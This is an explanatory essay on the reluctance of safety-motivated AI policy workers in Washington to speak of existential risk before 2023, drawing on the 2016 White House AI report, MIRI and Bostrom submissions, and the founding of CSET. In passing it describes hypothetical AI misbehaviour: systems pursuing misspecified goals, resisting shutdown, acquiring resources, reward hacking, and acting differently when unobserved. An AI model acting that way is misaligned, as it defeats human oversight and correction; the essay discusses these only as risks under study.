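# Avoiding talk of existential risk in Washington AI policy work before 2023

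## The unwritten advice, and who gave it

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or do permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. From around 2016, a small number of people took up AI policy work in Washington, D.C., because they feared this risk and expected the United States government to have a large say in the outcome. According to people who knew them, they seldom told officials about this fear before 2023. They talked instead about national security, competition with China, and what terrorists or hostile governments could do with AI. The habit weakened quickly in the spring of 2023, when many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. People in the field still disagree about whether the earlier caution was wise.

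The terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk because it covers only the chance that nobody survives. Catastrophic risk covers any very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions, even if humanity survives. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, for example by making weapons or attacking computer networks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. It is the hardest of these dangers to explain to a stranger, and it deeply worried many of the people who went to Washington.

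A speaker can also frame AI for an official as a matter of security (national defence, intelligence and stability between states) or of competitiveness (keeping the United States ahead of its rivals, above all China). Someone can sincerely hold either view and still worry about extinction, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when a speaker is avoiding the subject.

### The people and the money

These people worked in think tanks, congressional offices and federal agencies. "Safety-motivated" here describes those who chose AI policy mainly because they feared catastrophe from advanced AI. Many came from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives careers advice, steered readers towards government. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and also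 paid for much of the policy work.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, listed 37 grants in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). At least ten went to Washington institutions. The Center for a New American Security received four, the Wilson Center three, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the consultancy WestExec and Georgetown University's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) one each. People also moved between grantees. According to Brookings' profile *Carrick Flynn*, Flynn was the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, another grantee, and then a research fellow at CSET.

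The community was also small. Someone who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half wrote in an online discussion that they knew ten to twenty people fairly well who did AI policy full time or mainly out of concern for it, and had met perhaps a hundred more. Most had started before 2022. They held normal-seeming jobs, and the writer had come across no secret missions or powerful group coordinating them.

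Some months after he published the list, Muehlhauser wrote that the vast majority of the governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share his concern for the very long-run future and might never have heard of the idea. A think tank scholar who took a grant and wrote about AI and deterrence was quite possibly hiding nothing. The claim that people avoided talking about existential risk applies to the minority who were motivated by safety.

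### What the advice was

Nobody seems to have written this advice down as a rule. Later accounts, taken together, suggest it was roughly to say little about extinction in public, avoid the media, and, when asking an official for something, argue from a more immediate concern the official already had.

The fullest account is a November 2023 dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, between Oliver Habryka and a participant who signs as OliviaJ. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, and OliviaJ had moved to Washington to work on policy. Habryka recalled that for about five years, people in AI governance had usually argued loudest for talking less about existential risk in public, avoiding journalists and not approaching powerful people. He said they worried that doing otherwise "would make us look like clowns" and poison the well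 for everyone else.

OliviaJ described a milder version from her own practice. She was often tempted to mention existential risk only briefly, then dwell on whatever true concerns were closest to the listener's existing beliefs. These were usually misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists, or AI that could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks within a few years. Her list of things governance people might do also included asking everyone to keep quiet and avoid the media for fear of poisoning the well. She disliked this approach, but she did not treat it as something Habryka had invented. A campaigner who had spent time in Washington responded to the dialogue by saying that it was fairly common for people there to withhold information for strategic reasons, deliberately choose a misleading frame, or decide to say nothing.

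This is decent evidence that a norm existed, but poor evidence of how strong it was. It all comes from insiders writing half a year after the extinction statement, when it had become much easier to wish that people had spoken sooner. Habryka was a critic of the approach and watched it from California. He gave no names or dates for the advice, and by "governance people" he seems to have meant a community wider than Washington. OliviaJ was describing what she did in 2023, and others may have acted differently in 2019. Still, advice of this kind passes by word of mouth, so one would expect few written records whether the norm was strong or weak.

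### Traces on paper before 2023

Few written records of this advice exist, but one is *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2017. He said that a powerful AI system with a badly specified goal could be a global catastrophic risk, and he called Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to popularise this worry, essential reading for long-term work. But he also warned that newcomers could accidentally do more harm than good, for instance if they discredited the field by framing the problem "in a non-credible or sensationalist way". He told them to be cautious and to talk to experts in detail first. He also thought many people would need to work on short-term issues, such as driverless cars or drones, to build skills and credibility.

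A warning against sensationalism is much weaker than an instruction to keep quiet, but the later norm was based on the same idea, that one person's careless talk harms everyone who works on the subject.

80,000 Hours followed with a guide for Americans in 2019. It had interviewed, among others, three senior government officials, three federal employees and three congressional staffers, and it saw room for "hundreds of people" to build expertise. The summary of the original guide, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, opens by calling for work on policy relevant to the "long-term effects" of AI. It also mentions a possible race to the bottom on safety, but does not use the word "extinction". In July 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, the organisation revised the guide. The new version, *Working in US AI policy*, refers in its opening sentence to "long-term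 effects and potentially catastrophic risks", and later states the belief that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

In its revised guide, 80,000 Hours advised readers that being thoughtful and honest was one of the most robust ways to avoid doing harm, and that "scheming of any sort can be harmful". It never told them to hide their motives. A few lines later, though, it reminded them that anyone associated with a niche community such as effective altruism could damage the whole community's standing by acting badly in government. A nervous 25-year-old in a Senate office could have taken both pieces of advice to heart and concluded that the safest course was not to bring up existential risk.

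Muehlhauser wrote for two audiences within a year and adjusted his words to each. His 2020 account for general readers opened with the programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991. It described the funder's aims in terms of "catastrophic risks" from "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. He explained in a footnote that he often used the term because he hoped it was more concrete than alternatives such as "AI systems of likely longtermist importance". The following year he wrote freely of existential risk in a piece for people who already knew effective altruism, and warned that anyone without that background would find much of it easy to misunderstand. The two pieces do not contradict each other, and any staffer could have found both online.

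These people published their reasons openly online, which counts against any strong claim of concealment. If a norm held them back, it applied to meetings with officials, policy papers and the press.

### Why they kept quiet

The simplest motive was fear of ridicule. Before 2023, most people who worked on AI risk assumed that human extinction by machines lay outside the Overton window, the range of views that someone can voice in politics without being dismissed as absurd. The direct evidence for this assumption is surprisingly slight. OliviaJ had heard second-hand of at least one person whom a congressional office took less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staffers told her that the topic would be badly received, though they cited no particular case. She took their opinions seriously but said they had not changed her mind much, since she had already assumed that most people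 would find the subject weird. She cared about whether an awkward conversation today made people likelier to do good things later, either because a few of them came round or because the window shifted a little.

Even sympathetic officials presented a second difficulty, which people in this community call inferential distance: the number of steps a listener must be led through before a conclusion makes sense. To support a bill because it reduces extinction risk, a staffer has to accept that AI systems may come to outperform people at most things, perhaps soon, that such systems could pursue aims nobody intended, that people might be unable to stop them, and that the bill would make any of this less likely. Each step is open to dispute and takes time to explain, whereas the claim that a terrorist could use AI to help design a pathogen needs almost no explanation. OliviaJ wondered whether she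 should "bite the bullet of being confusing" and open meetings by saying that she feared humanity would go extinct within a decade. Habryka, otherwise the harsher critic, had a good deal of sympathy on this point. When he explained his own work to contractors and donors, some came away thinking that he ran a web start-up.

Other people worried that officials would believe AI might become powerful enough to overthrow humanity, and would decide to get it first. Brundage had warned in 2017 that an advocate could make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a strategic advantage over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation. Years later, a commenter in *davekasten's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, thought that alerting the government to the danger would probably slow AI down but could speed it up if officials concluded "build it first". Another participant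 thought there was little left to lose, since governments were already doing most of what someone who wanted to accelerate AI would ask of them. OliviaJ disliked asking people to be quiet for fear of looking foolish, but she leaned towards approving it when the fear was that government would accelerate AI.

Fear of starting a race can explain why people didn't mention extinction, but it can hardly justify talking about competition with China instead. If the danger was that officials would come to see AI as a prize in a contest between states, a competitiveness framing was a strange way to avoid it. Someone who kept quiet about extinction to avoid starting a race, and then argued for a policy on the ground that China was catching up, had arguably done what Brundage warned against. Misuse framings have less of this problem.

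Bad regulation was a related fear. In 2020 Muehlhauser asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk. He thought they might raise it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Laws are also hard to reverse. In a 2017 post since marked as no longer endorsed, the project manager of the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme wrote that it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for. The manager also reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing concrete policy too early, apart from a few robust recommendations.

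The most important reason advocates avoided talking about existential risk may have been that they had very little to ask for. A senator persuaded that AI might kill everyone would soon ask what to do about it. Brundage advised people with research experience to choose strategic analysis over advocacy because there were so few good proposals to promote. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* gives a similar account in hindsight. In 2016 the funder put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, but it saw few obvious ways to improve the outcome because the field was so young.

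Muehlhauser called the underlying problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, and he worked through what it does to the value of a grant. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of a large success stays at 40 percent, but a third of the remaining cases turn out to be harmful: a 40 percent chance of nothing and a 20 percent chance of losing 100 units. The expected value becomes

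0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and yet it has lost half its value. A funder that can tolerate a great many duds cannot tolerate many backfires, and Muehlhauser thought that backfires were a bigger worry in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical research on making AI systems do what their designers want.

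He was no more confident a year later. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he reported very little consensus on which goals were worth pursuing, or even on whether faster AI progress made existential catastrophe more or less likely. He advised people who shared his concerns to consider building credibility over many years of service, so that they could act once the right policies became clearer. Under that plan, speaking about extinction in 2019 would use up credibility before anyone knew which policies to use it for. The plan makes sense only if the right policies become clear in time, and if people who have avoided the subject for ten years are still willing and able to raise it.

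### Perhaps they meant what they said

All of these reasons apply only if people believed one thing and emphasised another, which may not be true of many in Washington. In the online discussion where the Washington worker described the size of the network, one participant said that people around Washington tend to put the odds of extinction at 0.5 to 10 percent, while 30 percent or more is common on LessWrong. The participant explained that people with the lower estimates give much more weight to actions that turn out well in worlds where humanity survives. Export controls, better testing and more technical expertise in government all look worthwhile to someone who expects humanity to survive. On this account, people in Washington talked mostly about security and misuse because those were most of what worried them.

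The funder's stated views fit this reading. Coefficient Giving says it thought in 2016, and still thinks, that the most likely outcomes from AI are positive. OliviaJ, who complained about people playing down their worries, added that many of them do not think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely and that they should not exaggerate either.

Low estimates of the risk explain a good deal of this reticence, and critics who hold very high estimates themselves tend to underrate that explanation, but it is incomplete. The range is one person's impression, with no time frame, and it is unclear whether it describes the safety-motivated group or everyone in AI policy whom that person had met. Even the bottom of the range, one chance in 200, means 40 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, and a person who believed that about any other technology would probably mention it. A low estimate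 explains why someone spends most of a meeting on other things, but not why they would ask colleagues to stay out of the newspapers. Explaining that requires another motive, such as fear of ridicule or of a race.

Some people probably wrote about subjects like Chinese chip factories because they sincerely cared about them, others did so strategically to avoid talking about existential risk, and some had both motives. It is hard to tell which from any single policy paper, because a sincere paper reads the same as a strategic one.

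### Protected credibility, or delayed attention

There are two hypotheses about what the caution achieved. The first is that it protected credibility. On this view, people who kept quiet about extinction won jobs, meetings and trust that franker colleagues would have lost, and later used that standing to secure policies that reduce the danger. Muehlhauser has defended something close to this. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes. He allowed that public argument might also be necessary, and that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people involved. He is not a neutral judge, because he spent years funding work of this kind.

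The other hypothesis is that the caution delayed attention to loss of control, which reached the political agenda later than it could have because officials spent years hearing about China and misuse from people whose deepest fear was something else. OliviaJ thought tone contributed to the delay. Someone who balances immense potential against immense risks in a briefing does not sound like a person "who thinks we all might die", and she suspected that this kept listeners from taking the matter seriously enough to consider major interventions. Habryka guessed that open warnings could have worked at least a year sooner, though he held that view loosely.

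The hypotheses are partly compatible. Silence could have helped a policy that security arguments were enough to pass, and hurt one that made sense only to someone worried about losing control of AI. We can't know how the years from 2016 to 2023 would have gone with franker advocates, so the evidence has to come from particular cases. The most useful are those in which somebody named the danger to officials early, because they show the consequences of doing so. Where people argued from security or competition and won, it matters whether the resulting law or institution did anything about loss of control.

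## The 2016 White House report that set superintelligence aside

Safety researchers told the White House about loss of control as early as the summer of 2016, because Barack Obama's administration had asked the public for advice on AI. The administration was preparing a broad report and wanted to know, among other things, how to keep the technology safe and under control. The National Science and Technology Council published the report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in October, three months before Obama left office. The report raised the possibility that machines far more intelligent than people could leave humanity extinct, but concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

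### Five workshops and a public inbox

The council coordinates science policy across the federal government. It gave the work to a new subcommittee with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Between May and July, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops with universities and other partners. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

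One of the workshops, held in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was entirely about safety and control. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, attended it, according to MIRI's newsletter (MIRI 2016). The speakers, some of whom MIRI listed in a later issue, included Dario Amodei, then at Google and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; and Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Matheny had earlier been at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so at least one government official at the workshop knew the argument about existential risk well.

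The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew 161 responses by its July deadline, and the office published them. Large companies and scientific societies wrote at length. One citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and another welcomed his new artificial overlords. With comments like these on the public record, people had reason to worry that talking about dangerous machines would make them look odd by association.

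### What the safety researchers asked for

In its submission, MIRI argued that the danger comes from designers giving a system a goal that leaves out something people care about, which the system then pursues too well. It has little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling. MIRI quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who said that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people value one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

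MIRI compared the problem to writing a tax code, where people exploit the gap between what the rules reward and what legislators wanted. An AI system would exploit such gaps at digital speed, without the goodwill and common sense that soften the effects of bad rules among humans. MIRI asked for research on how to specify goals, how to make systems pursue them reliably, and how to build systems that tolerate design errors, for example by letting people shut them down. It warned that developers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety, but it advised the government against "broad regulatory interventions".

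Nick Bostrom's submission for the Future of Humanity Institute, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also published, made much the same argument. He cited a survey in which most AI experts expected machines to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person before 2050. He wrote that accidents with sufficiently advanced systems "could pose serious risks to human society". But he called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", because existing systems were not nearly powerful enough to threaten society on that scale. He wanted officials to fund technical safety research and talk to groups that study long-term risks, including Open Philanthropy. Mallah, writing for the Future of Life Institute, proposed that at least 5 percent of AI funding go to safety and related work. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research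 in 2015, so 5 percent would have been about $55 million a year.

All three submissions discussed loss of control openly but carefully. None used the word "extinction", though the government's own authors wrote that humans might end up "extinct at worst".

### What the sceptics wrote

In a formal submission to the White House, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, urged officials to avoid talking about doomsday. Its analyst Ryan Hagemann wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He wanted regulators to stay out until the prospect of harm became realistic, and he feared that officials who speculated in public about movie-style disasters would invite reckless rules. Safety-motivated people later worried about this kind of ridicule.

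The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre was sceptical of fears of rogue AI because, it argued, they assume that machines can acquire a will and consciousness of their own, whereas AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". MIRI had explicitly denied that consciousness was the worry. Its concern was that a system could stay within the parameters people had set and still do something terrible, because the parameters were wrong. Everyone wrote to the same deadline, so the Chamber was responding to Hollywood's picture of AI rather than to MIRI, and its objection does not address MIRI's argument.

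The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest scientific society in the field, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that most AI researchers were sceptical about the "superintelligent AI" of Bostrom's book, and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. It offered no figures, and the survey that Bostrom cited points the other way, though he had co-written it. Most respondents thought general AI would eventually surpass human intelligence. The association did ask the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger.

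The sceptics and the safety researchers wanted nearly the same thing on regulation. The council reported a general consensus among respondents against broad rules for AI research or practice, and it could have included Bostrom and MIRI in that consensus.

### Why the fears changed so little

The National Science and Technology Council dealt with superintelligence in less than a page. Its argument runs as follows:

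1. General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. The fears should therefore have little impact on current policy, and should not be its main driver.

For the forecast, the council relied on a consensus of private-sector experts. The report's cover letter went further, calling general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet in a later chapter the council cited the survey that Bostrom had used, in which half of the researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. People who give even odds by 2040 would seldom call it very unlikely by 2036. The council answered that such predictions are highly uncertain and that the field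 has a long record of optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected computers to beat humans at chess within a decade, and it took forty years. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts, including confident ones that general AI is far off.

The claim that the policies would be almost the same is more plausible than critics might expect. The council thought the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term ones. Its chapter on safety borrowed examples about a cleaning robot from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Amodei and colleagues. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. This problem, called "reward hacking", is one of the four research topics that Bostrom had recommended because of his long-term concerns, but an engineer who has never thought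 about superintelligence also has good reason to solve it.

### Policies that would differ

Some policies do depend on whether the fears are justified. A government might limit the size of training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, until researchers knew how to control the results, but it would have no reason to accept the drawbacks of a limit if it thought the fears were groundless.

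Testing is a less obvious case, since everyone wants AI to be tested. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the most effective protection against unintended outcomes was to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each. But what goes on the list depends on who writes it. Someone who dismisses loss of control will check whether a system mislabels photographs, but probably not whether it resists being switched off or behaves differently when nobody is watching.

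The sharpest difference may be over the pace of research. The council wanted more federal money for AI research, and quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, who said his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough of" it. This is sensible if the fears are groundless, but if they are justified, faster progress without faster progress on safety could make things worse. The council endorsed long-term research and a "mature field of AI safety engineering", but it did not set aside a share of the money for safety, which Mallah had asked it to do.

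Two submissions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy at least partly support the council's view. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed finding hidden AI systems by their use of energy, chips and network capacity, which a government would need to do to enforce a limit on training. He wanted to stop organisations from secretly manipulating the public. Boeing suggested licensing AI systems as states license drivers, after tests of how they are likely to behave, because nobody can prove that a learning system will never do wrong. Both ideas look like policies against catastrophe, but both also had other grounds. Still, the council recommended neither for AI in general. How strict a licence should be also depends on how bad the worst failure could be.

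There is a further problem with the word "almost". Imagine two policy programmes that differ in a single measure. The measure costs 1 unit whatever happens, does no good if the fears are groundless, and prevents a loss of 1,000 units if they are justified. If *p* is the probability that they are justified, the measure is worth adopting when

*p* × 1,000 > 1,

that is, when *p* is greater than one in a thousand. The council could be right about 22 of its 23 recommendations and still be wrong to give the fears little weight, because the whole value of the remaining measure depends on them. Jason Matheny's recommendations to the Senate in March 2023 allow a more concrete test, item by item.

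The council has a decent defence, based on its forecast that general AI was far away. In 2016 no AI system could plausibly escape human control, so testing for loss of control would have revealed little, and any limit on training would have been a guess. Measures that matter only when general AI is near can wait if it is far away. On this reading, the policies are almost the same for now whether or not the government takes superintelligence seriously, but somebody has to notice when that changes.

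Officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI might be approaching. The researchers' answers included systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, and systems that transfer what they learn, such as a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. The National Science and Technology Council told its subcommittee to keep a list of such milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials. The council also asked companies to warn the government when they expected to reach one soon. By early 2023, six years after the Obama administration left office, members of the public could ask a chatbot for both the translation and the poem.

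### Obama, Clinton and the robots in Iowa

President Obama knew the argument himself. In an interview with *Wired* that autumn, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he answered questions about Bostrom's book. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it was coming. If it took three decades or five, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". His position was a more relaxed version of the council's, and it assumed that the warning would come early enough to use.

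Hillary Clinton, who was running to succeed Obama, described a more nervous atmosphere in her memoir *What Happened* (2017). She recalled that technologists and physicists had warned of an "existential security threat" from AI, and that every campaign trip to Silicon Valley left her more alarmed. She wrote that her staff "lived in fear that I'd start talking about 'the rise of the robots'" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added. A losing candidate's joke is weak evidence, but it comes from outside the small AI safety community. Her campaign staff, who had no movement to protect, apparently also thought the subject would make a speaker look foolish.

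### Tolerated, or futile

MIRI was pleased with the report. MIRI called the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable", and expected a deeper conversation among researchers to follow. The council had endorsed research and proposed no broad regulation, as MIRI had asked. It had also described the danger without mocking it, and had cited a paper, which MIRI counted as its own, on the poor record of AI predictions.

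Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, complained that officials had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, when the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that they understood this but were trying not to alarm the public, and he blamed that caution for their weak recommendations on transparency. He had no evidence about their motives, but if he was right, White House officials were also cautious about how AI would sound to the public.

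Researchers had raised loss of control with the government, and officials had invited them to a workshop, published their letters and repeated their concern in an official document. Someone deciding in 2017 how to talk to officials could have concluded that speaking openly about the risk was tolerated. But they could also have concluded that it was futile, because the same officials had decided that the concern should change almost nothing.

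The episode is weaker evidence than it seems that raising superintelligence with officials was futile, because the researchers had asked for so little. Bostrom himself had called regulation premature, so the council could hardly have refused him any. The main submissions had also stopped short of saying that AI might kill everyone, so the episode did not show how officials would respond to someone who said it. The report did contain a broad hint for anyone who hoped to influence federal policy. The council had written that the way to prepare for speculative risks was to attack "the less extreme risks already seen today". An advocate who took this at face value would stop bringing up superintelligence and instead raise a problem that officials already faced.

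## A security think tank paid for by a funder worried about catastrophe

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would help officials with questions they were already asking. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then. CSET set out to study how new technologies affect national security, beginning with AI, and to advise the government on them. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, was the former head of IARPA and already knew the argument about existential risk. Open Philanthropy and Georgetown publicly gave noticeably different reasons for the grant.

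### One grant, two explanations

Georgetown announced the centre on 28 February 2019. Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), a short notice about security and technology published the same day, described the centre and linked to the full grant page. The funder gave its reasons on that page, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* omits several of them.

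| | Open Philanthropy's grant page | Georgetown University's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" | The largest US centre on AI policy |
| Purpose | Good advice to policymakers over the long run, to raise AI's benefits and reduce its risks | Nonpartisan analysis of what new technologies mean for national security |
| What could go wrong | Accidents, arms races, hasty first strikes, deliberate misuse | "New risks" and "hazards", with no examples |
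| Why Matheny | Government experience, unusual attention to technological risk, an interest in doing as much good as possible | Government experience, knowledge of AI, a seat on the National Security Commission on AI |
| Regulation | Could come too early and do harm | No mention |
| Extinction | No mention | No mention |

Any university press office would have softened the text in much this way, and Georgetown did name the funder and the amount. The most important omission, though an unsurprising one for a press release, was that the new centre's main donor thought Washington had its priorities wrong. Open Philanthropy thought that people in national security and foreign policy were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much worse. It hoped that better advice would correct this.

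Open Philanthropy was not fully explicit either. Its case for the grant mentioned "long-term outcomes" and said that some of the most important risks were accidents, but it never used the words "extinction" or "existential". It also did not say what kind of accident it had in mind. An official would probably picture a misfired missile, while someone who had read Bostrom would also think of a system that nobody could switch off. CSET's staff reviewed the grant page before publication, so it is a somewhat franker public statement and does not reveal a secret motive behind the centre.

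The funder also listed its doubts. It thought the risks of advanced AI were still so speculative and poorly understood that useful advice might be premature. It worried that CSET might bring on regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI and security, but it believed the centre shared its caution and was well placed to "communicate carefully". In context, that phrase is about avoiding early regulation, which Bostrom and MIRI had also opposed in 2016, rather than keeping quiet about extinction. Still, the worry about regulation could lead people to avoid talking about extinction too, if they expected alarm to produce bad laws.

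### A Navy secretary on losing control

Open Philanthropy took its argument about superiority from *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*, a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Richard Danzig, who had been Bill Clinton's Secretary of the Navy, wrote the report. Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about it.

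Danzig accepted that American forces should want better technology than their rivals, partly because it deters attack. But deterrence works by influencing decisions to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents. Rivals also copy new technology quickly, often with lower safety standards and less money to enforce them. Each copy adds another complicated system that can interact with others in ways nobody planned. Progress towards superiority should therefore be expected to raise the risk of losing control. Danzig thought nobody could estimate that risk reliably, and he saw no way to eliminate it. He predicted that on a number of occasions the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

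Danzig was especially interested in emergent effects, which appear in a whole system though no single part has them. His example was the start of the First World War. In 1914 the great powers had railways, telegraphs and elaborate timetables for moving armies, and each feared that the others would mobilise first. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which retold the story from an interview with Danzig, the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France. His generals said no, because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The generals' plans combined to start a world war, though none of the generals had designed them to do that.

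The Pentagon's usual answer to fears about AI weapons was that a human would always make the final decision. Danzig thought this safeguard was of "little and declining benefit". In one of Breaking Defense's scenarios, a cybersecurity system wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the power grid to Russia. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would rely entirely on information from the system that made the mistake. Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents, to design systems that fail less disastrously, and to work with opponents such as China and Russia on shared controls and ways to report accidents.

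All this was respectable in Washington. The panel at CNAS's *"Technology Roulette" Report Launch* (2018) included a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from the research arms of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so a defence audience was evidently willing to hear about "loss of control" in 2018.

Danzig, however, used those words more broadly than AI safety researchers did. He meant that institutions lose control of technology through error, sabotage or unplanned interactions, and he applied the idea to escaped pathogens and computer viruses as well as AI. He came closest to the safety researchers' view when he told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons had been easier to contain because they cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or rewrite their own code. But he considered simple error far more likely than a hostile AI.

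Danzig also reprinted a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a research programme. Staff had to estimate how long a rival state or a terrorist group would take to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret developing it if somebody stole it. The list also covers defences, foreign misunderstandings and outside critics. It is a serious attempt to think about danger before building something, but none of its six questions is about a technology that might itself act against its makers.

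Danzig's later remarks make it unlikely that he was disguising a fear of superintelligence for a military audience. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he said he was sceptical about general AI and "even superintelligence", and urged the Pentagon to deal with the AI it already had. By then many prominent people discussed superintelligence openly, so he had no obvious reason to hide such a belief. Open Philanthropy had found an argument that served its purposes, made by someone who sincerely believed it for other reasons.

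### Skynet and digital Flubber

Matheny introduced the new centre in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. Asked how accurately the press portrayed AI, he said there was a lot of hype, and that the biggest worry was how "brittle and fragile" AI systems were, rather than how powerful. He said anyone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could break or fool most of them. In his view they would not lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but were "more likely to lead to digital Flubber", a reference to the bouncing green goo in a Disney comedy.

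Matheny's description of AI as brittle was fair in early 2019. But if brittleness is the problem, AI should become safer as it improves, and an official who had learned only that lesson would find each improvement reassuring. People who fear loss of control expect nearly the reverse, since a more capable system with the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively and be harder to stop. Matheny was talking about existing systems and may well have expected the advice to change as they improved, but he did not say so in the interview.

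He described three streams of work. The first would measure which countries led in AI, through data on investment, publications and hardware, although the funder had complained that this question got too much attention. The second would study talent, trade and the protection of information from theft. The last would look at how AI affects other strategic technologies and at Danzig's concern, how competing nations could "avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation".

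An analyst who studies the AI race may conclude that people exaggerate it. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and a former analyst at Open Philanthropy, urged a congressional commission on China in 2019 not to treat AI as a device that the United States could keep within its borders. She also thought talk of an AI arms race was premature. She advised people to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" in what they were about to say and see whether the sentence still made sense. This test is a good way to counter hype about China, but it would also make a warning about loss of control sound ridiculous, because people don't expect statistics to resist being switched off.

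She gave that advice in Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, an 80,000 Hours podcast. Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, also asked her whether people in Washington or at CSET thought about AI that learns general reasoning and can then move into new areas as a human would. Toner replied that it was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about on weekends. She said Washington had a "healthy skepticism" towards the idea, and CSET wanted to be useful for decisions coming up soon. Toner had little reason to play the subject down, because many of Wiblin's listeners cared a great deal about this kind of AI and would have been glad to hear that CSET was working on it. Her answer is therefore good evidence that CSET was not.

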